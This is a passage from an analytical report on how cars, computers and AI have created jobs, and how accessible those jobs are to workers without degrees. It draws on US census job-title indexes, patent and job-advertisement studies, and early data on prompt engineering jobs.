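| Making and repairing | Car mechanics | not separate | not separate | 448 | 693 |
| Making and repairing | Garage labourers, washers and greasers | 33 | 77 | 63 | 72 |
| Driving | Truck, bus and taxi drivers | 285 | 972 | 1,515 | 1,808 |
| Fuel and car sales | Filling-station and parking attendants | 18 | 144 | 245 | 253 |
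| Fuel and car sales | Owners and managers of car and parts dealers | 29 | 62 | 65 | 119 |

Before 1940 the census counted car mechanics with machinists and other mechanics, so only the last two columns are complete. In 1950 these occupations employed about 3.4 million people. Of these, 54% drove, 35% made or repaired cars, and 11% sold fuel or cars. The servicing share, which covers making and repairing, had grown from 30% in 1940 as the technology aged.

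Filling-station attendants are hard to classify. They worked in retail, but they also pumped fuel and often checked the oil and tyres, which is close to maintenance. If they are counted as servicing workers, the servicing share rises to 43% in 1950, though drivers would still be the largest group.

Car repair employed far more people than the upkeep of factory steam engines did, relative to the number of workers who used each technology. The 1950 census found one car mechanic for every 2.6 professional drivers. One likely reason is that a single engine powered hundreds of machines in a factory, while each car had its own engine. Most cars also belonged to private owners, who needed mechanics but did not add to the number of professional drivers.

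Most of these jobs were open to ordinary workers. Census staff classed drivers, attendants and most car-factory workers as operatives, and garage hands as labourers. Mechanics were craftsmen, and many needed years of experience. Leaving out the mechanics and the dealers, about three-quarters of the 3.4 million jobs in 1950 were ones people could learn quickly. Jobs making and repairing cars were much less open than driving jobs. Only 42% of the servicing jobs were below the craft level, compared with nearly all the driving jobs.

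These are gross figures, which don't subtract the many jobs held by ordinary workers that the car and the truck eliminated. In 1910 there were 441,000 teamsters, who drove wagons pulled by horses or mules, and 46,000 drivers of motor vehicles. The number of teamsters fell to 120,000 by 1930 and 23,000 by 1950. Subtracting the lost teamster jobs reduces the gain in driving jobs between 1910 and 1950 from about 1.76 million to 1.34 million. The number of people who ran livery stables, which hired out horses and carriages, also fell, from 35,000 in 1910 to 11,000 in 1920.

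The number of driving jobs fell when trucks first spread. Census figures adjusted to a single classification, which counts drivers of horse-drawn and motor vehicles together, show 735,000 drivers in 1910 and 641,000 in 1920. Registered trucks increased from 10,000 to 1.1 million over the same decade, but a truck driver could move so much more than a teamster that fewer drivers were needed. By 2000 there were 3.9 million drivers, so the early decline was a poor guide to the long-term effect of trucks on driving jobs.

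The early counts are also approximate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Occupational Trends in the United States 1900 to 1950* explains that its staff adjusted older figures to fit 1950 job definitions and estimated some of the missing ones. The large differences in the table would remain after any reasonable correction, but a change of a few thousand in the 1920 column means little.

The table leaves out most indirect jobs. Cars and better roads made it easier to eat out, and the number of people who prepared and served food rose from 323,000 in 1910 to 4.8 million in 2000. But rising incomes, growing cities and women moving into paid work had the same effect, and the census doesn't show how much each contributed. Even if cars caused only a tenth of the increase, that would be about 440,000 jobs, more than the number of operatives and labourers in car factories in 1950. Most of these jobs would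 have been open to ordinary workers.

Mechanics of all kinds, including those who repaired aircraft, telephones and factory machines, rose from 0.3% of American workers in 1910 to 3.9% in 1960. Their share then fell to 3.6% by 2000, as mechanization slowed and machines became more reliable and easier to repair.

### Computers: a small skilled core and a large body of users

The first commercial electronic computer went to its buyer in 1951. The census first counted computer specialists, such as programmers and systems analysts, in 1960, when there were 12,000. By 2000 there were about 2.5 million, or 1.9% of all workers.

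| Occupation | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Computer specialists | 12,000 (1960) | 2,496,000 (2000) |
| Office-machine operators, including keypunch operators | 150,000 (1950) | 571,000 (1970) |
| Office-machine repairers | 30,000 (1960) | 40,000 (1970) |
| Accountants and auditors | 477,000 (1960) | 1,795,000 (2000) |
| All clerical workers | 9,617,000 (1960) | 22,591,000 (2000) |

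The top three rows are mostly people who built, ran, fed or repaired machines, although the operators include many who used calculating and bookkeeping machines unrelated to computers. The bottom two rows are people in occupations that existed long before the computer and later came to use it. If user jobs include everyone who uses a computer at work, they outnumber servicing jobs many times over, but the computer did not create most of them. A truck driver's job can't exist without trucks, but bookkeepers worked on paper before there were computers. Accountancy grew partly because tax laws became more complicated and financial reporting rules became stricter, and nobody knows how many of the extra accountants owe their jobs to computers.

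Clerical work shows how computers could create jobs for some people and take them from others. The share of workers in clerical jobs rose from 5.2% in 1910 to 19.3% in 1980, then fell to 17.4% in 2000 as word processors, accounting software and cash machines took over parts of the work. Had the share stayed at its 1980 level, there would have been about 25 million clerical workers in 2000, or 2.4 million more than there were. The 2.4 million difference is almost exactly the number of computer specialists that year.

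The match is a coincidence, and a constant share is only a rough guide to what would have happened otherwise, but the comparison gives an idea of the scale. A school leaver could get most clerical jobs, while by 2000 most computer specialists had a degree. Counting only these two groups, computers left about as many jobs as before but fewer that ordinary workers could enter. Some clerical jobs held up, particularly those that involve dealing with people, such as receptionist, bill collector and doctor's office attendant.

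Computer work used to be easier to enter. In the 1950s and 1960s, when universities taught little computing, many employers picked trainee programmers by aptitude test. Entry requirements later rose, the opposite of what the theory of standardization predicts.

Computers also needed few people to repair them. In 1970 there were 14 office-machine operators for every office-machine repairer, compared with fewer than three professional drivers for every car mechanic in 1950. Some manufacturers' engineers who serviced large computers probably appear in other census categories, which would make the true ratio lower, but the difference from cars is large.

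### The rise and fall of keypunching

Ordinary workers mainly got into computing as keypunch operators. Early computers could not read a typed page, so an operator sat at a keyboard and punched the information into cards as patterns of holes. In many offices a second operator typed everything again on a verifying machine, which flagged any card that didn't match. Someone who could type could learn the job in weeks, and most operators were women.

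Punched cards were used in the 1890 census, before computers existed, but computers made card-punching a mass occupation. The 1970 census classification gave keypunch operators their own category. There were about a quarter of a million of them, somewhat less than half of the 571,000 office-machine operators that year. There were 40,000 office-machine repairers.

Keypunching fits the servicing definition fairly well, since its whole purpose was to put information into a form the machine could use. The fit is not perfect, because the employer was usually paying for a payroll or a set of accounts and had no interest in improving the computer. Data labelling fits more closely, and like keypunching it employs people to supply something the machine cannot yet get without them.

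The job disappeared in stages. From the mid-1960s, operators could type straight onto magnetic tape and later onto disks, which eliminated the cards but still required a typist. By 1980 census staff had replaced the keypunch category with one for data-entry keyers. Then other people took over the work. Bank tellers entered transactions at their own terminals, cashiers scanned barcodes, and eventually customers filled in their own details on web pages. By the early 2020s the United States had fewer than 200,000 data-entry keyers, although its workforce was twice as large as in 1970.

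Keypunching declined even though the number of computer specialists and the amount of information entered into computers kept rising. It declined because engineers found ways to have information collected where it first arose, either by workers as part of jobs they already did or by customers, who were not paid. This is a clear example of the problem Chopra raised about AI trainers.

But card punching lasted for decades, and a woman who learned it in 1950 could have made a career of it. Other offices also wanted her typing skills, so she was less at risk if the job disappeared than someone who had learned to operate only one kind of machine.

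### Attributing jobs to the personal computer

Some researchers have tried to estimate how many jobs a technology caused, rather than only count occupations. The best-known figure for computers comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated in 2017 that the personal computer had produced a net gain of nearly 16 million American jobs since 1980. *We find a long historical record of innovation that shows technological change* (2018), Job Market Monitor's repost of a summary of the estimate, reports that computers created more than 19 million jobs between 1980 and 2015 and destroyed about 3.5 million. McKinsey estimated that about 90% of the net gain was outside the technology-producing sector.

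These estimates partly agree with the census. If 10% of a net gain of 15.7 million jobs was in the technology sector, that is about 1.6 million jobs, the same order of magnitude as the 2.5 million computer specialists in 2000, many of whom worked for banks, hospitals and other computer users. The estimated loss of 3.5 million jobs is also plausible compared with the 2.4 million clerical jobs that were missing by 2000.

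The remaining 14 million or so are much harder to check. They include jobs in online retail, which the summary counts as created by the computer. Many of the people who pack boxes for online shops would otherwise have sold the same goods across a counter, or worked somewhere else. The summary lists losses among bookkeepers, auditing clerks, secretaries and typists, but not shop assistants. Any estimate of how many jobs the computer created depends on a guess about what the economy would have looked like without it, and a different guess could change the total by millions.

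The summary also gives the 15.7 million jobs as 18% of all net employment created in the period, which doesn't match total employment growth. American employment rose from about 99 million in 1980 to about 149 million in 2015, a gain of 50 million, and 15.7 million is 31% of that. For 15.7 million to be 18%, the gain would have had to be 87 million. McKinsey may have used a different base, such as growth in expanding occupations only.

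McKinsey also has a commercial interest, because it advises companies on adopting new technology and a reassuring history makes that advice easier to sell. This doesn't make its estimate wrong. Its main finding, that most of the jobs were outside the technology sector, agrees in direction with the records for steam and cars. But the size of the net gain depends on McKinsey's assumptions, so the figure isn't a measurement in the way a census count can be.

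Even if the figure of 19 million is right, it doesn't show how many of the jobs were open to ordinary workers. The industries in the summary range from enterprise software, where most jobs need a degree or specialist experience, to online retail, where a warehouse can train a new packer in a few days.

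## Census records of new job titles

A count of mechanics or clerks shows how large an occupation became, but not how many of its workers were doing a new kind of work, because the Census Bureau's occupations are too broad. In 2000, manicurists were counted as "miscellaneous personal appearance workers". The job titles within each occupation are more detailed. The Bureau's clerks sort people's written answers using an alphabetical index of more than 30,000 titles, each of which belongs to one occupation. Researchers can find new titles by comparing successive editions of the index.

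### How a title enters the index

According to *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), census clerks who keep finding a job description they cannot classify tell their managers, who decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to list. A title therefore enters the index when a job has become fairly common, which may be long after somebody first did it. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in the next, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until the 1950 edition.

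Not every added title describes a new kind of work. The Bureau also rewords old titles and removes gendered ones such as "key boy", and it doesn't mark which entries are new. Autor and colleagues compared the editions by computer and checked the results by hand. They kept a title only if it added a specialization, a tool or method, or a professional or educational requirement. They left out "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed.

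Many of the "new" titles that passed this test name old activities that had grown into trades of their own, rather than inventions. The census added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. People had done both jobs for much longer, but by then enough people made a living from them.

The Bureau doesn't systematically delete titles that seem extinct, because someone may report one again. The index therefore can't show how many kinds of work have disappeared, and figures based on it count new titles without subtracting lost ones.

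### From titles to workers

Public census files give the number of people in each occupation but not under each title. *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (Lin 2009) therefore assumes that every title in an occupation has the same number of workers. If an occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, 5% of its workers count as doing new work. In 2000, 29 of the 30 titles for network systems and data communication analysts were new, including "chat room host", so nearly everyone in that occupation counted as doing new work. Lin took some of the title lists from the census index and others from the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*.

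By this rule, 8.5% of American workers in 1980 did work that had no title in 1965, and 4.4% in 2000 did work that had no title in 1990. These figures come from different lists and cover different numbers of years, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown. Autor and colleagues later applied the same rule to eight decades of the census index. They estimated that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 held titles added since 1940, with 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

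Lin tested the rule on an April 1971 survey that recorded detailed titles for most of the workers it covered. Across occupations, the share of titles that were new explained 64% of the variation in the share of workers who held new titles. If anything, new titles had more workers each than old ones, which suggested that the rule underestimated the share of workers in them. But only 3,885 of the 12,695 titles appeared in the survey.

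In 2026 Autor and colleagues replaced the assumption with workers' own written answers. They used the confidential responses of about 18.4 million workers to the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, for 2011 and 2014 to 2023. After correcting the spelling, they compared each answer with every index title in the same occupation and scored the overlap from 0 to 1, according to how many three-letter sequences the two had in common. They assigned each worker the title with the highest score. If that title was new and the score was at least 0.5, they counted the worker as doing new work, and otherwise as doing old work. For 1940 and 1950, whose full census records are public, they used software that compares the meanings of phrases and set a stricter threshold of 0.7.

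The two methods give very different answers for titles introduced since 1970.

| Occupation group | New titles as a share of all titles | Workers found in new titles |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 45% | 7% |
| Transportation | 25% | 7% |
| Production | 29% | 15% |
| Technicians | 39% | 39% |
| Health services | 43% | 54% |
| All occupations | 33% | 18% |

Part of the reason is that Lin's rule assumes a new title has its full number of workers as soon as it enters the index. Most people in sales probably still do jobs that existed in 1970, however many specialities the index has added since. The estimate of 60% since 1940 is likely to be too high as well, though perhaps by less, because the older titles have had longer to gain workers. Nobody can check it directly, because the Bureau revised its occupation codes so heavily between 1970 and 1980 that recent answers cannot be matched to earlier titles.

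The direct count may be somewhat low. The index includes catch-all titles for people who give few details, such as "computer consultant", which was added in 2000. Autor and colleagues treated all such titles as old because vague answers match them too easily, so a person who wrote only "computer consultant" probably counts as doing old work.

### How much new work comes from technology

In 2011–2023, 18.3% of American workers held job titles introduced since 1970. In 1950, 7.2% held titles introduced since 1930. The first figure covers five decades of new titles and the second covers two, so the pace per decade looks about the same (7.2 × 2.5 = 18.0). Autor and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison, since new titles don't gain workers at a steady rate.

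Autor and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to estimate how much of this new work came from technology. They gave it each title with its broader occupation and decade, and asked whether technology or demand for more specific services had driven the new work. It labelled 15,419 of 28,007 titles (55%) as technology-driven. They counted unclear cases as not linked to technology.

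Technology-linked titles account for a smaller share of workers in new work than of new titles. The share of people in new work who held a technology-linked title fell from 46% in 1950 to 33% in 2011–2023. Technology-linked new work still grew from 3.3% to 6.0% of all workers, but other new work grew faster.

These shares depend on how the model classified the titles. Autor and colleagues classified 100 of the titles themselves and agreed with the model on 95. This suggests that the model is usually right about a title, but the check counted rare and common titles equally, and one mistake about a title with a million workers would matter more than dozens of mistakes about titles with a few hundred. The model also classified titles without any description of the work involved.

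Technology-linked titles cover people who use a technology, such as "automatic welding machine operator", as well as people who service one, such as "technician, wind turbine". Autor and colleagues didn't separate the two, so the share of recent new work that consists of servicing machines or software must be below roughly 33%. This limit applies only to new titles, because servicing jobs under old titles, such as electrician, don't count as new work.

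New work linked to technology has also moved to different parts of the labour market. The totals in the table combine occupation groups from Autor and colleagues' figures.

| Where people in technology-linked new work were employed | 1950 | 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Production, clerical, construction, transportation, farming and mining | 88% | 36% |
| Professional, technical and managerial | 10% | 61% |
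| Sales and services | 1% | 3% |

In 1950, new jobs that came with a technology were usually in factories, in offices or on building sites, where few employers asked for a degree. Now they are usually in occupational groups where many employers ask for one. These groups are only a rough guide to who can get the jobs, because technicians, who make up 24 of the 61 points, often have a two-year degree or less.

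The other two-thirds of new work, in titles unrelated to technology, is not especially open to ordinary workers either. By the same figures, about half of the people in these titles are managers, professionals or technicians. Another 27% work in health, personal, cleaning or protective services, compared with 2% of the people in technology-linked titles.

### Who holds the new jobs

More educated people are more likely to hold new job titles, but the gap is modest. In 2011–2023, workers with a bachelor's degree were 5.2 percentage points more likely to hold one than high school graduates of the same age, sex and race, and workers who had not finished high school were 2.5 points less likely. On average, 18.3% of workers held new titles, so many people without degrees did too. Most of the gap arises because graduates work in occupations with more new titles. Among people in the same occupation,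 industry and county, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points for a bachelor's degree, although it is 2.9 points for advanced degrees.

Lin estimated that in 1980, when the newest occupations were mainly in engineering, high school graduates were somewhat more likely than other groups to be in new work. In 1990 and 2000, college graduates were well ahead. Lin's examples of new work were software engineering for college graduates and installing telecommunications lines for people with a high school diploma.

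After adjusting for occupation, industry and county, workers under 30 are the most likely to hold a new job title, by 0.4 points over workers aged 30 to 54 and 0.8 points over those aged 55 to 64. Without the adjustment, workers aged 30 to 54 are 1.3 points ahead of those under 30. Age therefore matters less than MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* (2026), an article about the research, implies when it reports that people under 30 benefit more than any other age group. The self-employed are about 3 points less likely than employees to be in new work, a larger gap than these differences by age.

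New work also tends to go to people who have had it before. Autor and colleagues traced 1.8 million workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Of those with a new job title in 1940, 19% had one in 1950, compared with 7.5% of the whole group. Some had moved to an even newer title. The traced workers are mostly men, because the tracing relied on surnames.

For ordinary workers, the more important change is in the kind of new job available. Among people with less than four years of college, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40% of new work in 1940–1950. They now make up less than 25%, and health and personal services have overtaken them. More than half of workers in low-paid health services hold a title that did not exist in 1970, but fewer than 2% hold a technology-linked title. The new service jobs also tend to pay less than the factory and office jobs they have replaced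 as a source of new work.

Autor and colleagues used patents to investigate why new titles appear where they do. They compared the text of each American patent from 1920 to 2018 with each occupation's job titles, which describe what the occupation provides, and with its tasks. They classed a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled the titles and as automating it if it resembled the tasks. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails augments the work of nail technicians, while a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing replaces part of the work of mail handlers.

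New titles appeared more often in occupations with many augmenting patents, and employment there grew. Automating patents did not bring new titles, and they reduced employment. These results held when Autor and colleagues used only the differences in patenting that came from breakthrough patents two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because growing occupations attracted inventors. The job losses linked to automating patents were larger after 1980 than before, while the gains from augmenting patents were not, although Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too coarse to establish whether the effects changed.

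Patents explain little of the new work in personal services, where augmenting inventions were rare. Autor and colleagues attribute part of this work to changes in the population's age structure, which raised demand for some services. So most of the main new jobs for people without a degree in recent decades did not involve servicing a technology, and many may not have come from technology at all. Some could still be indirect jobs, if people bought more care because technology had made them richer, but job titles can't show whether that happened.

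### Pay in new work

New work pays more on average. Economists usually express such gaps in log points, which are 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of two wages. Small gaps are almost the same in log points as in percent, so 3.8 log points is 3.9%. Larger gaps differ more, and 70 log points means one wage is about twice the other.

People in technology-linked new work earn 3.8 log points more than people in old work who have similar personal characteristics and are in the same occupation, industry and county. For other new work, the premium is 1.0 log points. On a salary of $50,000, these premiums are about $1,900 and $500 a year. They are based on annual earnings, so part of the gap could come from longer hours.

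The premium depends strongly on how recently the title entered the index. The table compares each group with people whose titles existed before 1970, with log points converted to percentages. "Like for like" means after adjusting for occupation, place and personal characteristics.

| Title introduced | Technology-linked, overall | Technology-linked, like for like | Other new work, overall | Other new work, like for like |
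|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +101% | +9.6% | −10% | +3.1% |
| 1980–2000 | +66% | +4.0% | +2% | +0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | +23% | +0.2% | +17% | −1.3% |

Holders of the newest technology-linked job titles earn about twice as much as people in old work, mostly because they are in well-paid occupations such as computing. Holders of the newest titles unrelated to technology earn 10% less than people in old work, although they earn slightly more than similar people in the same occupations. The overall pay gaps are more useful to someone wondering what sort of job technology creates, while the pay gaps between similar people in the same occupation are more useful to someone who could move to a newer speciality within their occupation.

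Like for like, the pay premium for technology-linked work falls from 9.1 log points for the newest titles to about zero for the oldest. This fits the idea that pay falls as scarce skills become common, but the data cover only the 2010s and early 2020s, so they don't show what a job introduced in 1975 paid in 1980. Recent titles may simply belong to better jobs. Autor and colleagues reply that the decline appears in both kinds of new work, and that there is no obvious reason why the newest titles of both kinds should be better. This makes it more plausible that the premium fades over time, but doesn't prove it. The researchers also can't tell whether older skills lost value because more people learned them or because fewer employers wanted them.

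Another possibility is that new work attracts people who would earn more in any job. The workers traced from 1940 to 1950 provide a partial test. People who were in new work in 1940 earned about 1 log point more in 1950 than similar people who were not, whatever they were doing by then. Adjusting for their 1940 earnings cuts this gap to 0.7 log points and makes it statistically weak. The premium for being in new work in 1950 barely changes, at 3.4 log points.

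Lin's method had produced a much larger premium, more than 30 log points in 1990 and 2000. Without individual titles, Lin could only compare occupations with many new titles to occupations with few, so the estimate included the higher pay of whole occupations such as software engineering.

### The wartime plants

During the Second World War the American government paid for large new factories to make aircraft, steel, synthetic rubber and ammunition. The military wanted many of them built away from established industrial cities, for security and to avoid bottlenecks. Garin and Rothbaum (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, found that counties that got a plant had looked much like others of similar size beforehand, so the placement of the plants comes close to a natural experiment.

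Autor and colleagues used the same counties to test whether a sudden demand for labour creates new kinds of job. In 1940 the share of workers in new job titles was nearly the same in counties with and without plants. By 1950 it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and 0.61 points higher within manufacturing. Between 85 and 90% of the difference was technology-linked. That figure covers only the extra new work in counties with plants, although MIT's article gives it as the technology-driven share of all new work from 1940 to 1950. Nationally, 46% of new work in 1950 was technology-linked.

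Some of the new technical jobs went to local workers as well as newcomers. People who already worked in those counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely than similar people elsewhere to be in new work by 1950, wherever they lived by then. The average was 5.7%, so their chances were about 7% higher. The effect was small, at 35 extra people in new titles for every 10,000 workers.

The plants helped local people far more through ordinary factory work than through new kinds of work. Garin and Rothbaum found that men born in these counties in the 18 years before the war later earned about $1,200 a year more, in 2020 dollars, than men born in similar counties, or 2.5%. Sons of the poorest families gained around $1,800, and sons of the richest gained nothing. The men's schooling improved too little to explain the gain, which was concentrated among those who stayed. This suggests it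 came from better-paid factory jobs close to home. Women's own earnings did not rise. Autor and colleagues calculate that new work was too small a part of the change to account for the men's gain.

Garin and Rothbaum doubt that a new factory would do the same today. The wartime plants needed many semi-skilled workers, faced little foreign competition and operated when unions were strong. They found no comparable effect on local wages from large plants that opened in the late twentieth century.

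### Few AI titles so far

The index lists "artificial intelligence specialist" under computer scientists and systems analysts, but the AI jobs of recent years are missing. Autor and colleagues' list ends with the 2018 edition, four years before ChatGPT brought generative AI, software that writes text or makes images, to the general public. Their survey answers run to 2023, but someone who wrote "prompt engineer" that year would have matched another title in the same occupation or fallen below the threshold, and would probably have been counted as doing old work. The Bureau also made minor revisions for the 2020 data year, according to its *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations*, but these too came before ChatGPT.

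How soon the index lists many AI titles will depend partly on the Census Bureau's priorities. The 1990 and 2010 editions added very few titles, which Autor and colleagues attribute to administrative choices rather than a lull in new work. A typical new title enters the index in the decade when its use in books peaks, or the decade before, so a job that employers began to advertise in 2023 could be common for years before it is listed.

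Autor told MIT that it is too early to judge what new work AI will bring or who will be able to do it. He and his coauthors suggest finding out sooner by looking for new clusters of job descriptions in the survey answers, instead of waiting for a clerk to propose a title. The answers are confidential, and researchers can read recent ones only inside the government's secure research facilities. So far, nobody has linked new titles to individual workers in this way outside the United States.

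## Job advertisements for new technologies, including AI

The Census Bureau may take a decade or more to list a new job title, but employers advertise a new kind of job as soon as they want to fill it. Lightcast, a labour-market data company formerly called Burning Glass, collects nearly every online job advertisement in the United States. The ads usually list duties and tools, so researchers can see what sort of worker employers want for a technology and whether that worker will make it or use it.

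### From patents to job ads

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, tracked 1,286 technologies through 51 million American job ads from 2010 to 2019. To avoid picking the technologies by hand, they searched about three million patents awarded to American inventors for two-word phrases that appeared at least twice in a single patent, and found 17 million. They checked these against a large collection of older writing and removed the ones Americans already used before 1970, such as "equipment used". They then removed phrases whose patents had few citations, which left 36,563.

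Many entries in the list, such as "Parkinson's disease" and "account management", did not name a technology. To filter these out, Kalyani and colleagues looked up each entry in Wikipedia and checked its section headings. Articles about technologies tend to have headings such as "applications" and "types", while articles about diseases or business methods have headings such as "symptoms" and "strategy". Research assistants judged 700 entries by hand and agreed with this rule 73% of the time. Some mistakes remain, including "adverse event", but the main results held when the researchers removed the doubtful entries.

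Each technology has an emergence year, the first year in which it had reached 100 patents, weighted by citations, and its patenting was about to grow by at least 10% a year for five years. By this rule, the personal computer emerged in 1982, machine learning in 1992, the smartphone in 2001 and the self-driving car in 2007.

The researchers then searched the ads for the phrases, skipping the first and last 50 words, where employers usually describe themselves. In a hand check of 1,000 ads, 91% of the mentions concerned something the worker would do, though this could be as minor as entering data on a touch screen. Mobile phones appeared in 1.8 million ads, machine learning in 491,000 and self-driving cars in fewer than 19,000. The occupations where employers mention new technologies most are largely the same ones where Autor and colleagues, using a quite different kind of record, found the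 most new job titles.

### Schooling falls slowly as a technology ages

Only a limited number of ads in the database listed a schooling requirement, so Kalyani and colleagues assigned each ad the share of college graduates among people in that occupation in 2015. Their figure of 57.1% for a technology's first jobs that require a college degree is therefore the share of people in those kinds of occupation who had one, compared with 30.3% of everyone in the same survey.

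They call the fall in this figure over time skill broadening. Thirty years after a technology emerges, the average is still 50.2%. These main figures are for the technologies that company executives discussed most often with investors, which account for about three-quarters of the ads. The table shows how the result changes with the comparison.

| Comparison | College level at emergence | Fall per year, in percentage points | Years to reach the national average |
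|---|---|---|---|
| Most-discussed technologies | 57.1% | 0.23 | 117 |
| All technologies with at least 1,000 ads | 59.1% | 0.29 | 100 |
| The same, adjusted for calendar year | 57.5% | 0.22 | 124 |
| The same, each technology compared only with itself | 63.9% | 0.49 | 68 |

On any of these estimates, the jobs around a technology take generations to become as open as the average job. The last row shows the fastest fall but is the least reliable. The average schooling level of all online job ads fell by about 0.7% a year over the period, whatever technology they mentioned. The last row's fall of 0.49 points a year from 63.9 is about 0.8%, so most of it could come from a change in the kinds of job employers advertise online. Kalyani and colleagues could not adjust for the calendar year in the last row, because a single technology's age and the calendar year rise together.

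The study's ads cover only one decade, in which the personal computer went from 28 to 37 years old and the self-driving car from 3 to 12. The 30-year decline is therefore estimated by combining technologies of different ages, which assumes that young ones will develop as old ones did. Given the margin of error, the true fall over 30 years for the most-discussed technologies could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 12 points.

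A technology's age explains less than 2% of the variation in schooling levels in these data, so the average is a poor guide to any one technology. Computer programming, for instance, became harder to enter over the decades.

Even at the start, 43% of people in these occupations don't have a college degree, compared with 57% who do, and 30 years of broadening raises the share without one to 50%. For ordinary workers, growth in the number of jobs probably matters more than this change in share. If the number of ads doubled over those 30 years, jobs below college level would rise from 43 to 100 for every 100 original ads, and the change in share would account for only 14 of the extra 57. But some of the people without degrees are experienced specialists, so fewer than 43 of the first 100 jobs would be accessible under the one-year rule.

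The researchers used each occupation's schooling in 2015, so they could detect broadening only when employers shifted hiring to different occupations, for instance from engineers to sales staff. The measure would not change if employers stopped asking data analysts for degrees.

### Making a technology and using it

Kalyani and colleagues also sorted the ads into jobs making a technology, which they call research, development and production, and jobs using it. They started with phrases such as "to design" and "to build", then used software that finds words used in similar contexts to suggest more. They kept a suggested phrase only if at least eight out of ten sample ads containing it were about making something. An ad counts as making if one of these phrases appears within 15 words of the technology's name, and otherwise as using. For example, designing graphics for a virtual-reality system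 counts as making, while selling cinema tickets from a tablet counts as using.

Jobs using a technology spread across the country much faster than jobs making it. Across 917 urban areas, the unevenness in the distribution of ads shrank by about 3.6% a year for jobs using a technology and 1.4% for jobs making it. At those rates, it would halve in about 19 years for using and 50 for making. The cities whose inventors filed most of the early patents lose their lead in jobs making the technology so slowly, if at all, that the decline could not be distinguished from zero. For machine learning, those cities are New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco.

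An ordinary worker who lives elsewhere is therefore likely to first encounter a new technology in a job that uses it. But technologies spread faster to new places than to new occupations. Unevenness across occupations fell by 0.7% a year, compared with 1.8% across urban areas, and it hardly fell across industries.

The shift from making a technology to using it accounts for about a fifth of the skill broadening. As a technology ages, a smaller share of its ads are for jobs making it, which are mostly in graduate occupations. When Kalyani and colleagues adjusted for this share, the yearly fall in schooling shrank by 22%, from 0.288 to 0.224 points. Most of the reduction came from research and development, since adjusting for production alone reduced the fall by only 7%. They take the result as tentative support for standardization, in which firms simplify a technology as it ages.

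The fall grew to 0.340 points a year after adjustment for the share of ads that ask for training or experience. If workers without degrees were instead getting in by learning the technology in courses or earlier jobs, this adjustment should also have shrunk the fall. Employers who ask for experience with a technology tend to be hiring in graduate occupations, so they seem to want experience as well as a degree.

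These results leave almost four-fifths of the broadening unexplained. Some of that may come from changes among the jobs that use a technology, for example if financial analysts used tablets before waiters did.

The sorting is rough. When members of the team read 1,000 ads, they found that the phrase list had correctly identified only 63.1% of the making ads and 68.1% of the using ads, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. If the mistakes are random, they make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true difference in how fast the two kinds of job spread is probably larger than the measured one. The shift from making to using would then account for more than a fifth of the broadening.

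But some of the mistakes are probably not random. Ads for people to repair or maintain a technology rarely mention designing or building it, so they can easily fall under "use". Kalyani and colleagues list repair and maintenance among the jobs that involve using smartphones. Phone repair is a servicing job, so "making" covers only part of servicing, and the missing part can be large, as it was for cars.

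Ads also describe the worker an employer hopes for, who may differ from the one hired. A graduate, for example, may take a job that didn't require a degree. Ads don't record jobs that the technology destroyed. Employers also eventually stop naming a technology that everyone uses, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Few ads for receptionists mention the telephone. This probably hides many of the most accessible jobs, because employers needn't mention a tool that anyone can use, so jobs that use new technologies may be opening to ordinary workers faster than measured.

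Firms may have more trouble staffing new and old technologies than those in between. Tambe (2026), in *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, matched job ads with workers' résumés and found that the gap between the skills firms want and the skills workers have is wide when a technology is new, narrows, and then widens again, perhaps because fewer people learn an old technology.

### Prompt engineering as a job

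Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, looked for a while like the first new occupation to come from generative AI. In July 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute advertised for a senior prompt engineer at £65,000 to £135,000 a year and asked for experience with specific prompting techniques.

Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), in *Prompt Engineer*, searched LinkedIn in 60 countries on 7 April 2025 for ads for prompt engineers and four established occupations: data analyst, data scientist, data engineer and machine learning engineer. Of the 20,662 ads they analysed, only 72 (0.35%) were for prompt engineers. The share among ads for all kinds of work must have been far smaller.

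Employers who did advertise for prompt engineers emphasised knowledge of AI, communication, prompt design and creative problem-solving, a mix that differed significantly from what employers wanted in the other four occupations. Vu and Oppenlaender concluded that prompting is a distinct skill used within many jobs, not a profession of its own. They argue that the timing of their study made them more likely to find prompt engineers. People still wrote most prompts by hand that spring, and AI agents, which can carry out long tasks and write their own prompts, came into everyday use only late in 2025. Vu and Oppenlaender expect the number of dedicated prompt engineering jobs to have fallen since, but they have not tested this.

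The search covered only exact job titles, so it missed ads for the same work under other names. It excluded "AI engineer" because employers use that title for several different jobs, some of which may consist largely of prompting. If so, prompting work is more common than the 72 ads suggest, but the additional jobs normally require an engineer.

According to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025), the number of job ads listing prompting as a skill rose from 1,400 in 2023 to nearly 6,300 in 2024. The 2024 figure is only about 1% of the 628,000 American ads that *By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025) found to list at least one AI skill that year. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records fewer ads naming ChatGPT and chatbots in 2025 than in 2024, and many more naming AI agents.

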